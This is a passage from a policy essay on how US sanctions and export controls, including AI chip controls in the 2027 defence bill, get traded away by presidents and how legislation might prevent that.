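On December 19, 2018, the administration told Congress that it would remove the three companies from the sanctions list. Deripaska had to reduce his stake in each to below 50 per cent and give up control, and most directors of En+ and Rusal had to be independent (International Trade Insights (2019)). He remained under sanctions himself. The Treasury had sanctioned the companies because he controlled them, so these terms addressed the original problem, unlike a share of chip revenue. Critics thought the terms were a sham because he could still control the companies through relatives.

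On January 16, the Senate voted 57 to 42 to move towards blocking the decision to lift the sanctions (Senate Democrats, *Wrap Up for Wednesday, January 16, 2019*, 2019). Eleven Republicans broke with the president, but the attempt failed because ending debate required 60 votes. The next day, the House voted 362 to 53 against the decision, with 136 Republicans in the majority. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on January 27.

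Even 60 senators would probably not have been enough, because the president could have vetoed the resolution. The House easily had the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, but the Senate was nine votes short.

Congress may also have voted without knowing the full terms. According to CQ's *2019 Key Votes* (2020), the New York Times reported days after the votes that a confidential arrangement with the Treasury let Deripaska keep majority ownership of En+. He had also reportedly transferred shares to his children before the sanctions began. Section 216 requires a president to describe an action and give reasons for it, but doesn't expressly require that Congress see every document.

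The review did force the administration to announce its plan, wait, and defend it in public, which no official had to do for ZTE. Some senators evidently want to widen the review. A bill to do so, listed in The Lobby News' *A bill to amend the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act* (2026), went to committee in April 2026.

### Belarus trades prisoners

Section 216 covers Russia but not its ally Belarus, whose president, Alexander Lukashenko, has ruled for more than three decades. The United States sanctioned Belarusian companies largely through executive orders, and since 2025 the Trump administration has exchanged relief for prisoners in instalments:

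| Date | What Belarus gave | What the United States gave |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 51 prisoners | Relief for the airline Belavia |
| December 2025 | 123 prisoners | An end to the embargo on potash, a fertiliser and a major Belarusian export |
| March 2026 | 250 prisoners | Relief for two state banks and the finance ministry, and removal of the remaining sanctions on potash companies |
| September 2026 | 25 prisoners | Relief for two manufacturers |

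The Polish research institute OSW (2025) called the potash embargo the most severe part of the American sanctions. The American envoy, John Coale, credited the March terms to "direct, hard-nosed diplomacy" (RFE/RL). *Belarus frees 25 prisoners in exchange for the US lifting some sanctions* (Karmanau, 2026) reports that Coale called the September exchange "an interim deal", with more to follow.

Western countries imposed these sanctions because Lukashenko crushed protests after a disputed election in 2020 and let Russia invade Ukraine from Belarusian territory in 2022. Freeing prisoners is relevant to the repression but not to the war, so the exchanges were only partly deal-driven reversals.

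There is a good case for these deals. They have freed hundreds of people from prison, and a government has no reason to change its conduct if sanctions will stay whatever it does, so sanctions meant to change behaviour have to be tradeable for that behaviour. A control meant to deny someone a dangerous capability is different, because it protects nobody once they have it.

But Lukashenko can arrest more people. Human rights activists counted nearly 500 new political prisoners in 2025, according to Kyiv Post's *Belarus Releases 250 Political Prisoners in Exchange For Further US Sanctions Relief*, and 887 people were still in prison on political grounds after the September 2026 release. Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, the opposition leader in exile, said that for Lukashenko a prisoner is "something he can trade and then replace with new hostages". If Washington eases sanctions in return for each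 release but doesn't penalize new arrests, it may encourage arrests as well as releases.

### Jackson-Vanik outlives its purpose

A much older law made it harder for presidents to bargain with Moscow. In 1972 the Nixon administration signed a trade agreement that promised the Soviet Union normal tariffs. Late that year the Soviet government severely restricted emigration, making it almost impossible for Soviet Jews to move to Israel. Congress responded with the Jackson-Vanik amendment to the Trade Act of 1974 (Pregelj 2005, *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment*), which denied normal tariffs and government credit to communist countries that did not let their citizens leave freely. President Ford signed it in January 1975, and Moscow cancelled the trade agreement within days.

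A president could grant normal tariffs under the amendment either by reporting to Congress twice a year that the country fully complied or by issuing a yearly waiver, which required a finding that the waiver would promote free emigration. Congress could overturn either by joint resolution, and the country also needed a trade agreement that Congress had approved. A president therefore couldn't waive the rule in return for something unrelated, such as investment, without at least claiming a benefit for would-be emigrants.

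After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russians could leave freely. Russia got normal tariffs under a waiver in June 1992 and has counted as fully compliant since September 1994, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Permanent Normal Trade Relations (PNTR) Status for Russia and U.S.-Russian Economic Ties* (2013). But Congress released Russia from the amendment only in December 2012, 18 years later. In the meantime it released Kyrgyzstan, Georgia, Armenia and Ukraine, which annoyed Russian leaders.

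The delay did little harm at first. Russia paid normal tariffs throughout, and presidents renewed its status with almost no opposition in Congress, so the leftover law was mostly an insult. That changed in August 2012, when Russia joined the World Trade Organization, whose members must give one another normal tariffs without conditions. Until the United States did so, its exporters could miss out on some of the concessions Russia had made on joining.

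Congress then acted within four months, by 365 votes to 43 in the House and 92 to 4 in the Senate. The same bill included new sanctions on people involved in the imprisonment of Sergei Magnitsky, a Russian lawyer who had died in custody. So legislators also traded away an obsolete restriction, though in exchange for another human rights law.

### Cuba and the licences inside the embargo

President Kennedy imposed the embargo on Cuba by proclamation in 1962, and for decades a successor could have lifted most of it the same way. In February 1996 Cuban fighter jets shot down two small planes flown by an exile group from Florida, killing four people. The next month President Clinton signed the Helms-Burton Act, which wrote the embargo regulations into law as they stood on March 1. A president can now suspend the embargo only after finding that a transitional government is in power, and can end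 it only after finding that an elected government is. Among other conditions, a transitional government must have freed all political prisoners and may not include Fidel or Raúl Castro.

However, the regulations that Congress wrote into law had always let the Treasury license exceptions, and later administrations held that this power had survived. President Obama used it heavily from 2014 to 2016, when he widened the legal reasons for travelling to Cuba, eased limits on sending money there, and let American airlines and telephone companies do business on the island. He asked Congress to lift the embargo itself, but it refused. In 2017 President Trump began to reverse many of the changes.

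Because the embargo on Cuba was in statute, Obama could offer companies only permissions that the next president could withdraw. In 2016, the Treasury allowed the hotel chain Starwood to run a hotel in Havana. Marriott bought Starwood shortly afterwards, and in 2020 the Treasury ordered Marriott to stop running the hotel.

Another part of the act shows how waivers can make a legal right unusable. Title III lets Americans sue companies that profit from property the Cuban government confiscated, but a president may suspend that right for six months at a time. Presidents of both parties kept suspending it for 23 years, so nobody could sue until Trump let the suits begin in 2019.

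Cuban Americans pressed for the Helms-Burton Act and defended it afterwards, and many of them lived in Florida, then an important swing state. Their support makes it hard to know how much the statute achieved on its own. Without the statute, Obama might have ended the embargo outright, or he might have decided that doing so would cause too much political damage in Florida.

### South Africa and a list of conditions

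The Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act became law on October 2, 1986, over President Reagan's veto. He had imposed milder sanctions on South Africa by executive order a year earlier, partly to head off legislation. The act banned new investment and imports of South African coal, steel, textiles, food and gold coins, among other things.

The Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986 included an early control on computers. It banned computer exports to the South African military, police and other agencies that enforced apartheid, and allowed exports to other government bodies only if a system was in place to verify how they used the computers. The January 2026 rule on the H200 chip relies much more on promises by the exporter and the buyer.

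Under section 311 of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 99-440* (1986), the main sanctions would end if the South African government did five things:

- Free Nelson Mandela and everyone else it held for political beliefs or without a proper trial.
- End the state of emergency and free those detained under it.
- Legalise democratic political parties and let people of all races take part in politics.
- Repeal two laws, one that classified people by race and one that dictated where each race could live.
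- Agree to negotiate in good faith with representatives of the black majority, without preconditions.

A president could also suspend the sanctions earlier if South Africa had freed the prisoners, met three of the other four conditions and made substantial progress towards ending apartheid. Congress would then have 30 days to object.

One notable escape clause in the act let a president lift a ban that was making the United States more dependent on the Soviet bloc for coal or strategic minerals, but only if the weight of imports exceeded the average for 1981 to 1985. The Commerce Department had to report the figures for that period, and the president had to update the current figures every 30 days. Publishing these figures would have made it harder for a president to use the clause as a pretext.

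On July 10, 1991, President George H. W. Bush concluded that South Africa had taken all five steps and ordered agencies to end the sanctions in *Executive Order 12769* (Bush (1991)). By then Mandela had been free for 17 months, and the South African parliament had just repealed the two race laws. The African National Congress, Mandela's party, objected that the government still held political prisoners. But the act required no waiting period or vote once all five steps were taken, so Bush's finding was enough to end the sanctions. Congress repealed the rest of the act in 1993, and the last parts expired in June 1994, after an elected government took office (U.S. Code (2020)).

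A statute could not guarantee vigorous enforcement either. The act banned imports of uranium ore and uranium oxide, but the Reagan administration kept allowing imports of South African uranium that a processor had converted into a different compound.

Of these sanctions, the ones on South Africa came closest to passing the test that a rule should change only when the evidence does. Congress wrote down in advance what would count as evidence, and most of it was easy to observe.

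### Syria's waivers and what investors wanted

The Caesar Act of 2019 required sanctions on foreigners who did significant business with the Syrian government or its oil industry. Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and on May 13, 2025, President Trump announced that he would lift the sanctions on Syria. He could end the sanctions based on executive orders himself, and did so on June 30, removing 518 names from the Treasury's list, but he could lift the Caesar Act sanctions only temporarily.

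According to Just Security's *Caesar Act Repeal and the Syria Sanctions Removal Report Card*, the secretary of state could waive the act for 180 days by certifying that this served national security, or suspend it for 180 days by certifying that Syria had met seven conditions, such as acting to destroy its chemical weapons. The administration used the waiver, the easier option, on May 23 and suspended the act in November, when the new Syrian president visited the White House.

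Both permissions could be renewed, but neither satisfied investors. The World Bank estimates that rebuilding Syria will cost $216 billion, and few companies will build a power station under a permission that lasts six months. The statute let the president grant relief but limited how much he could offer.

Congress repealed the Caesar Act on December 18, 2025, in section 8369 of that year's defence bill (*S. 1071*). For four years, the president must report every 180 days on whether Syria is fighting terrorist groups, protecting minorities and meeting six other standards. If Syria falls short in two reports in a row, the president "may consider" sanctions on individuals, but the Caesar Act sanctions do not return automatically. Some lawmakers had wanted to keep the act on the books, according to Jewish Insider's *2026 defense bill includes unconditional repeal of Syria sanctions, Iraq war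 authorizations* (2025).

The repeal of the Caesar Act followed a real change in the risk, because the government the act was written to punish no longer existed. The act's supporters had also changed their minds. The Syrian Emergency Task Force, an American advocacy group that had campaigned for the law, welcomed its repeal in *U.S. Senate Passes NDAA, Indefinitely Repealing Caesar Act Without Conditions* (2025).

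Syria then came off the list of state sponsors of terrorism, which had kept it under some of the strictest export controls. Congress did not block the move during a 45-day review that ended on August 22, 2026, according to Anadolu's *Syria says end of US congressional review clears key hurdle*.

### Legal form or political support?

| Case | Legal form | Waiver power | Review by Congress | Organised supporters | Outcome |
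|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE, 2018 | BIS order | None needed | None | Senators from both parties | BIS lifted the ban after 89 days; a statutory procurement ban followed |
| Rusal and En+, 2018–2019 | Executive orders | None needed | 30 days under section 216 | Democrats and many Republicans | The Treasury lifted the sanctions despite majorities against it in both chambers |
| Belarus, 2025–2026 | Mostly executive orders | None needed | None | Belarusian exiles and human rights groups | Relief in instalments, in return for prisoners |
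| Jackson-Vanik, Russia, 1975–2012 | Statute | Yearly, if it would promote emigration | Joint resolution of disapproval | Jewish groups and trade unions | Lasted 18 years after Russia complied |
| Cuba, from 1996 | Statute based on earlier regulations | Broad licences; six-month suspensions of the right to sue | Joint resolution against ending the embargo | Cuban Americans | Obama loosened it and Trump tightened it again, but the core survived both |
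| South Africa, 1986–1991 | Statute passed over a veto | Narrow, for coal and strategic minerals | 30 days for early suspension | Churches, unions, students and black members of Congress | Ended when the president judged the conditions met |
| Syria, 2019–2025 | Statute, alongside executive orders | 180 days at a time | Certification to Congress | Syrian American groups, until Assad fell | Waiver, suspension, then repeal |

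Officials ended the executive sanctions in the table without new legislation, while the original concern still at least partly applied. None of the statutes ended before its conditions were met or its target had changed. This suggests that putting a rule into law protects it, but strong political support could also explain the difference. Congress passes sanctions statutes when many people care strongly about an issue, and those people are still there when a president wants a deal. Two-thirds of both chambers wanted sanctions on South Africa in 1986, so even an executive order might have been hard to lift.

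Rusal and Jackson-Vanik help separate the two explanations. In January 2019 majorities in both chambers wanted to keep the sanctions on Rusal, but the sanctions ended anyway. By the late 1990s hardly anyone worried about emigration from Russia, the original reason for Jackson-Vanik, but the restriction stayed. Both times the result was whatever the law provided for if Congress failed to act. This is the best evidence in the table that legal form has an effect of its own. It isn't conclusive, because legislators may have kept Jackson-Vanik on Russia out of general distrust of Moscow, and keeping it had few drawbacks for them.

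Senate procedure explains part of the effect. In most cases, 41 senators can block a bill or resolution by refusing to end debate. That lets them keep a sanction in place when lifting it requires a bill. But when Congress must pass a resolution to stop a president from lifting a sanction, 41 senators can let the president go ahead, as 42 did on Rusal. Reviews like the one in section 216 are therefore a much weaker check on the president than they seem.

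A statute with a broad waiver protects a rule only a little better than an executive order does. Presidents used such waivers to suspend the right to sue over Cuban property for 23 years, and to suspend Caesar Act sanctions on Syria five months after Assad fell. They had less room when a waiver required a specific finding, such as one about emigration under Jackson-Vanik or about mineral imports from South Africa. Time limits also mattered, mostly because they made a president's favours less valuable to recipients.

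Seven cases can't establish any of this firmly. All seven are well known, so they are probably more dramatic than the typical sanction, and officials add and remove hundreds of lesser names without much notice. Large statistical studies could in principle do better, but they usually compare the governments involved. McGillivray and Stam (2004), for example, found that a change of leader affected how long sanctions lasted in undemocratic countries but not in democracies. That fits the idea that policy is less stable where it depends on one person, but it can't show whether sanctions in American statutes last longer than those in American executive orders.

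Controls on AI chips most closely resemble the ZTE ban. BIS runs them under broad authority from Congress, no statute specifies when they should end, and they have no organised supporters comparable to Cuban Americans or the anti-apartheid movement. Congress could list conditions for lifting them, as it did for South Africa, but good conditions would be harder to write. Anyone could see whether Mandela was still in prison, but judging whether a chip is no longer dangerous requires Chinese production figures, secret intelligence and forecasts of what AI models will soon be able to do. The officials who want a deal may control much of that evidence.

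## Can legislation stop an administration from trading a rule away?

In early December 2026 Congress was close to writing limits on AI chip exports into law. Leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach three chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Such a statute can stop officials from trading away an export licence, but it does much less to stop them from leaving the law unenforced, as they did for a year with the law on TikTok.

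### Three bills in the 2027 defence bill

Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers use it to carry proposals that a president might veto as standalone bills. President Trump vetoed the NDAA in December 2020, and Congress overrode him nine days later.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the 2027 defense bill on June 10 by 18 votes to 9 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*). In July senators prepared an amendment containing all three chip bills, versions of which had already passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee with bipartisan support (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. He endorsed the bills on December 3, the day Jensen Huang testified to his committee (Political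 Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). As of December 4, the leaders had not released the final text but expected to within days (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

The AI OVERWATCH Act is the most important of the three. As Faisal describes the compromise, it would bar sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress would get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The compromise also covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres, which BIS restricted by rule in November.

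The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. A text published by the House Rules Committee would give the Commerce Department one year to require security mechanisms on exported advanced chips, which in practice means tracking the chips' location or monitoring inventories. Mollman and Feldman report that Huang conceded the problem to Scott: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

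The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators have already weakened it. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the current version would allow it with American permission.

Beijing denounced the bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The bills also face opposition on the American right, where Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that the controls would harm the American chip industry and had no place in a defence bill.

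### How the GAIN AI Act disappeared

A similar effort had failed a year earlier. In October 2025 the Senate passed a 2026 defence bill that included the GAIN AI Act. The act would have required chipmakers seeking export licences to submit a "Certification of Priority for United States Customers", according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. Nvidia lobbied against the act with White House backing, and negotiators removed it from the bill. Banks, the act's Republican sponsor, told Huang at the December 2026 hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. Huang said he didn't recall Nvidia's comment about the bill.

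The White House prevailed on the chips in those negotiations, though MeriTalk reports that the compromise also left out a Trump-backed ban on state AI laws. The House Armed Services Committee released the compromise on December 7, and the next day President Trump announced that China could buy the H200.

The GAIN AI Act would have put American customers first, but it would not have banned those sales. In January BIS included much the same idea in the H200 rule. Banks now presents this as a success, and his press release, carried in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), describes the rule as incorporating the act's "core principles". However, BIS decides whether exporters have met the conditions in its own rules, and it evidently applied this one loosely. A statute would at least have given American customers still waiting for chips a clear legal requirement to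 cite.

### What the AI OVERWATCH texts require

Representative Brian Mast introduced the first version 11 days after the H200 announcement. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reported that it covered any chip at least as capable as the H20. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced a Senate version in April 2026. In June Mast offered a revised text as an amendment to the House defence bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) shows how the amendment would work.

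Mast's text divides data-centre chips into two classes. BIS would have to deny every licence to send a "restricted" chip to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba, or to a company based there. A chip is restricted if its total processing performance (TPP) is 21,000 or more, the ceiling BIS chose in January. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, would be restricted because its TPP is about 36,000. The H200, at about 15,800, would be in the "covered" class, for which BIS could still grant licences.

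A company could try to design a new chip just under the ceiling, as Nvidia did with the H20. Half a B200, for example, would have a TPP of about 18,000. Mast's text limits this option by setting a lower threshold, a TPP of 4,800, for any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026. It also covers chips with fast memory, including the H20, despite that chip's slow processing.

For each licence to sell a covered chip, BIS would have to send two congressional committees the application, the proposed licence, several certifications and the analysis behind them. One certification is that the government has no information that the buyer supports the Chinese military, intelligence or surveillance services, even indirectly. An official would struggle to sign that honestly about Tencent, which is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The director of national intelligence could attach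 a dissenting assessment of how the sale would affect American leadership in AI.

These are much stronger requirements than anything in the January rule, and the ban on restricted chips has no waiver. But the text has some gaps that an official who wanted a deal could use:

- BIS must deny all licences for covered chips until 14 days after the commerce secretary sends Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The strategy has no deadline, so the secretary decides when sales can resume.
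- The strategy must estimate China's chip production and judge whether American sales would slow it. These are the facts the administration never published about the H200. Yet licensing resumes whatever the strategy finds.
- Two years after the strategy, BIS may change the thresholds if the interagency Operating Committee agrees by majority vote and BIS first consults Congress. The change must do no harm to national security, but no one outside the executive branch checks that.
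- BIS may designate American companies as "trusted", and they could then send chips without a licence to their own data centres in most countries. BIS writes the standards and picks the companies, so the designation is a favour that officials can trade.

The versions also differ on how much power Congress gets. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced in April, makes BIS wait 30 days after notifying the committees but gives them no special way to block a licence. Mast's text includes one, and the December compromise reportedly keeps it.

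The other large change is that the compromise guarantees the ban on restricted chips for only 18 months, while Mast's version had no end date. If the president signs the bill in December 2026 and the period starts then, the guarantee ends in June 2028, about seven months before he leaves office. Banks describes the bill as reinforcing President Trump's existing policy, which it would mostly do for Blackwell chips. It would prevent a Blackwell deal at a summit in 2027, but perhaps not at one in the autumn of 2028.

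### Forty years of trying to block arms sales

Supporters of AI OVERWATCH compare its review to the one for weapons. FDD Action (2026), a conservative advocacy group, promised "the same oversight process used since 1976 for arms sales", but that process is much weaker now than it was in 1976.

The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 required presidents to notify Congress of large arms sales and gave it 30 days to object. Majorities in both chambers could stop a sale by concurrent resolution, which the president can't veto. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the House alone had overturned an official's decision to let a man stay in the country. The Supreme Court ruled that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president, who can veto it. In 1986 Congress rewrote the arms law to require a joint resolution, which the president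 can veto like any other bill.

Congress has never blocked an arms sale with a joint resolution. It came closest in 1986, when the Senate voted 73 to 22 and the House 356 to 62 against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed the resolution and removed the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, from the package. The Senate's 66 to 34 vote to override the veto fell one vote short of the required two-thirds.

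In May 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency, which the arms law allows, and skipped the 30-day wait for 22 sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan worth about $8 billion. The Senate passed resolutions against all 22 sales. The House passed three of them, and the president vetoed all three. The Senate's votes to override the vetoes were 45 to 40, 45 to 39 and 46 to 41, each short of the required two-thirds of senators voting.

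The review has still had some influence. The president left the Stingers out of the 1986 sale because he needed votes. Officials also often consult the committees before they give formal notice, and members of Congress have delayed or changed sales at that stage. But this influence depends on officials wanting to avoid a fight with Congress, and in 2019 they were willing to have one.

Mast's text is stronger than the arms law in that it has no emergency exception, but it is weaker in other ways. It lacks the arms law's fast track in the Senate, which stops a committee from keeping a resolution off the floor and a minority from preventing a vote by refusing to end debate. A resolution would also block a sale only if it became law within 30 days. A president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill, so to overcome a veto, both chambers would have to pass the resolution by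 about the eighteenth day and then override the veto at once. Congress could still pass an ordinary law against the sale later, but by then BIS could have issued the licence.

### What if a sale needed a yes from Congress?

Congress could instead forbid a sale until both chambers have approved it. This is consistent with *Chadha*, since the approval would itself be a law. Supporters of the sale, rather than its opponents, would then have to win the votes. The table assumes that every member votes and that the vice president breaks ties in the president's favour.

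| Rule | Votes needed to stop a sale the president wants |
|---|---|
| Concurrent resolution, as for arms before 1983 | 218 representatives and 51 senators |
| Joint resolution of disapproval, as for arms today | 290 representatives and 67 senators |
| Required approval, with a Senate fast track | 218 representatives or 51 senators |
| Required approval, without a fast track | 218 representatives or 41 senators |

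Under the current rule for arms sales, 34 senators are enough to save a sale, but if Congress had to approve each sale, a majority of either chamber could block it. Had members voted the same way, that requirement would have blocked the 2019 sales that reached the House, because 237 or 238 members opposed each one.

The disadvantage is the workload. BIS had approved 21 applications for chips to China by May 2026, and Congress could hardly vote on each one in both chambers. It could instead vote once a year on a total number of chips, or on a performance ceiling, and leave BIS to judge individual buyers. Another solution is to copy the rules for nuclear exports. Under the Atomic Energy Act, a nuclear cooperation agreement with another country takes effect unless Congress passes a law against it, provided it meets a list of safeguards. An agreement that falls short needs Congress's approval.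 Similarly, a chip law could send licences that met strict conditions through the ordinary review, and require a president who wanted to ignore a condition to win a vote in Congress.

Requiring congressional approval would also move some of the bargaining to Congress. A company that now needs to persuade one president would have to persuade hundreds of legislators. That is harder but still possible, as the fate of the GAIN AI Act shows. Legislators could also attach an approval to a must-pass bill as easily as they can attach a ban.

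### The TikTok law

The votes in Congress matter little if the executive ignores the law they produce. In April 2024 Congress passed a law, by 360 votes to 58 in the House, that required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business by January 19, 2025. After that date, app stores and hosting companies that kept an unsold TikTok running could owe $5,000 for each American user, or $850 billion for 170 million users. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on January 17, 2025.

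The law let a president extend the deadline only once, by up to 90 days, and only after certifying to Congress that ByteDance had a buyer, had made significant progress and had signed binding agreements. President Trump certified none of this. On January 20 he ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he extended the pause with four more orders. He also said in March that he might lower tariffs on China in return for its approval of a sale.

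Apple and Google removed TikTok from their app stores when the law took effect, and for almost four weeks they gave the statute more weight than the president's order. They restored the app on February 13, after Attorney General Pam Bondi assured them in writing that they faced no legal risk. In some of her letters, which became public in July, the Justice Department said it was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against the companies, which went further than a promise to delay enforcement.

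Nobody stopped the pause in enforcement, because Congress had given enforcement to the attorney general alone and courts rarely review a decision not to enforce a law. The pause ended only in January 2026, when a group of investors took over most of TikTok's American business. ByteDance kept just under 20 per cent, the most the law allows. MGX, the Emirati company that BIS would soon promise favourable treatment on chips, took 15 per cent. The law also let the president decide whether the sale was good enough.

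ByteDance had resisted a sale for years and probably would not have agreed to one without the statute. But the ban, which was meant to take effect on a fixed day, became something the president could bargain with, even though the statute had passed with large majorities, set a precise deadline and heavy penalties, and been upheld by a unanimous Supreme Court.

A ban on chip licences is somewhat harder to evade in this way. TikTok's partners only had to keep providing a service, whereas BIS would have to issue a licence that the law required it to deny. Courts can still enforce that kind of clear and specific prohibition against BIS. The president could instead tell Nvidia that it could ship Blackwell chips without a licence and no one would prosecute. But a new administration might reject that promise, since the government generally has five years to act on an export violation. Apple and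 Google took a similar risk, however, and nobody has tested in court whether a letter like Bondi's binds the next attorney general.

### Drafting against a future deal

The TikTok case suggests that a statute should depend as little as possible on the officials it restrains. Numerical thresholds help because anyone with a data sheet can work out whether a chip's TPP is above 21,000, whereas an official can certify almost any sale as harmless to national security.

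Conditions on waivers are useful only if ignoring them has consequences. The TikTok law's conditions for an extension were as tight as those in many sanctions laws, but the president paused enforcement without using the waiver. A drafter could add that any shipment made without a valid licence or waiver remains illegal whatever an official has promised, and could give later administrations more time to prosecute. Companies would then have to consider whether a future president might prosecute them for shipments the current one had allowed.

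AI OVERWATCH would require BIS to give its findings to two committees, whereas only an announcement preceded the H200 rule. But under existing law, the public sees licensing records only if a committee releases them, as Mast's committee did in November. If the law required an unclassified version of each finding to be published before a sale, disclosure would not depend on who chairs the committee. Some details, such as a company's prices or the name of an intelligence source, would have to stay secret, but the government's estimate of Chinese chip production could probably be public.

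The compromise is weakest on the conditions for ending a control. An 18-month ban expires on a set date whether or not the risk has changed, so it fails the test that a rule should change only when the evidence does. Mast's strategy document comes closer because it covers the right questions. A better law would tie the ban's end to the answers. For instance, it might keep the ban until the director of national intelligence found that China could make a stated number of equivalent chips itself, and then let the limit rise. The administration's own argument for a ceiling that follows Huawei's progress would fit such a law well.

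Congress could let injured companies or state attorneys general sue, so that enforcement would not depend only on the executive. The main obstacle is that federal courts hear only plaintiffs with a concrete injury of their own. An American firm might qualify if Nvidia had delayed its order to supply a Chinese buyer, but a citizen who feared that the chips would help train a dangerous model almost certainly would not.

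Congress could also bar the use of federal money to issue licences for restricted chips, and officials who spent money in breach of the ban would commit an offence. The prison at Guantánamo Bay is an encouraging precedent. Since 2011 Congress has barred the use of funds to move detainees to the United States, and the ban has held even under presidents who wanted to close the prison.

A related condition on Guantánamo transfers failed in 2014, when President Obama exchanged five Taliban detainees for Bowe Bergdahl, a captured American soldier. The law required 30 days' notice to Congress before any such transfer. The administration gave none, arguing that delay could have endangered Bergdahl's life. GAO concluded that the Defense Department had spent about $988,000 illegally, but the detainees had already gone and prosecutors brought no charges. For chips, a funding condition can restrict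 the staff and money officials need to issue a licence, but it can't stop them from leaving a ban unenforced, because that requires no spending.

### When thresholds go stale

The usual objection to writing such rules into law is that technology changes faster than Congress legislates. Export limits on computers are an example. In 1997 Congress required exporters to give notice before selling computers above 2,000 million theoretical operations per second to countries such as China and Russia. A president could raise the limit, but only 180 days after reporting to Congress. Within two years Apple was advertising a desktop computer as so fast that the government had classified it as a weapon. Congress shortened the wait to 60 days in 2000, and in January 2002 President George W. Bush announced a limit of 190,000 million, 95 times the original.

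The limit for computers did become silly, but it kept changing because Congress had included a way to change it. Sellers mainly lost a few months of sales each time. AI OVERWATCH is stricter, since Mast's text allows no change for two years after the strategy. That would be a long wait if Huawei suddenly began to mass-produce a chip better than the H200, because Nvidia would lose customers with little effect on China.

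Thresholds can also become too loose. A limit on each chip does not stop a buyer from linking thousands of permitted ones, and better software gets more out of the same hardware every year. BIS would keep its powers under the Export Control Reform Act to tighten controls on permitted chips, so a fixed threshold in the statute would serve as a minimum. However, the exemption for trusted American companies would limit BIS's power to require licences from them, and a loosening written into statute is as hard to undo as a statutory ban.

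Emergencies are a more serious worry. Most of them call for tighter controls, which BIS could still impose in a day. But suppose China cut off rare earths again and offered to resume exports in return for Blackwell chips. A president bound by statute couldn't agree, and American factories might close. According to commitment theory, Beijing would have less reason to demand chips if it knew the president had no power to grant them, which is probably right. But China could still withhold rare earths for other reasons, and the president would have one less thing to offer. Congress could pass a law in such a crisis, but it took four months to act after Russia joined the World Trade Organization, and a car factory without rare-earth magnets may have to close sooner than that.

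Several designs try to make a rule flexible without making it easy to trade away. One is a sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless Congress renews it. This forces Congress to re-examine the evidence, but it also gives opponents a date to wait for, and 41 senators can then block renewal. Putting the expiry date on the exemption is safer. For example, a licence to sell H200s might expire after one year unless renewed on the basis of a new finding, while the underlying ban stayed in force.

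Updating thresholds by published rule seems more promising. Congress would set the purpose and the method, and BIS would calculate new limits every year from data it had to publish. Export rules are exempt from public comment and judicial review, so Congress would have to restore both for these updates to keep officials from passing off any concession as a technical correction.

Legislation could also make loosening a rule slower than tightening it. For example, BIS could restrict a chip overnight but have to publish its reasons and wait 90 days before allowing sales again. Such a delay would have given critics time to ask, before H20 sales resumed in 2025, whether the risk of the chip being used in a Chinese supercomputer had changed. But a delay can't stop a determined president, and it would cost exporters money even when there were good reasons to loosen the rule.

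### Tightening can be for sale too

Making controls easy to tighten gives officials something else to trade, because an official who can quickly impose a restriction can also offer to lift it. Making restrictions slow to lift would let officials demand more in exchange for not imposing them. If the law had required a 90-day wait before Commerce could lift its June 2026 order, Anthropic would have lost its best models for three months instead of 18 days, even though the company fixed the flaw.

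Bills on the release of AI models, including the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, have to deal with this problem above all. A statute could settle whether the government may stop a dangerous model, which is doubtful under export law. But if it granted that power without requiring a published standard, it would strengthen the legal basis for the June letter without fixing the letter's worst feature, the lack of such a standard. Companies would then have even more reason to please whoever held the power.

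A law could let officials restrict a model immediately, but only for two weeks unless they showed a judge evidence of a specific danger and stated what the developer must do to remove it. The same test would apply to every model with the same capability, so Commerce would have had to explain why it restricted Fable 5 when other models could complete the same exploit. An emergency restriction on chips could likewise lapse unless BIS published a finding that supported it.

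If emergency restrictions expire automatically, an official who has been offered something in exchange for lifting one can let it run out without signing anything. The law would therefore need to require a published explanation for dropping a restriction as well as for extending it. The official could still write a dishonest explanation, but the next administration, or a committee with a different chair, could later compare it with the intelligence.

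## Can independent regulators, courts and disclosure rules prevent it?

For most of the twentieth century, Congress kept some decisions out of the president's control by giving them to commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that most such protections are unconstitutional. Courts, ethics laws and disclosure rules remain, but courts in particular are much better at stopping officials who tighten a rule unlawfully than officials who loosen one in return for a benefit.

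### From Humphrey's Executor to Slaughter

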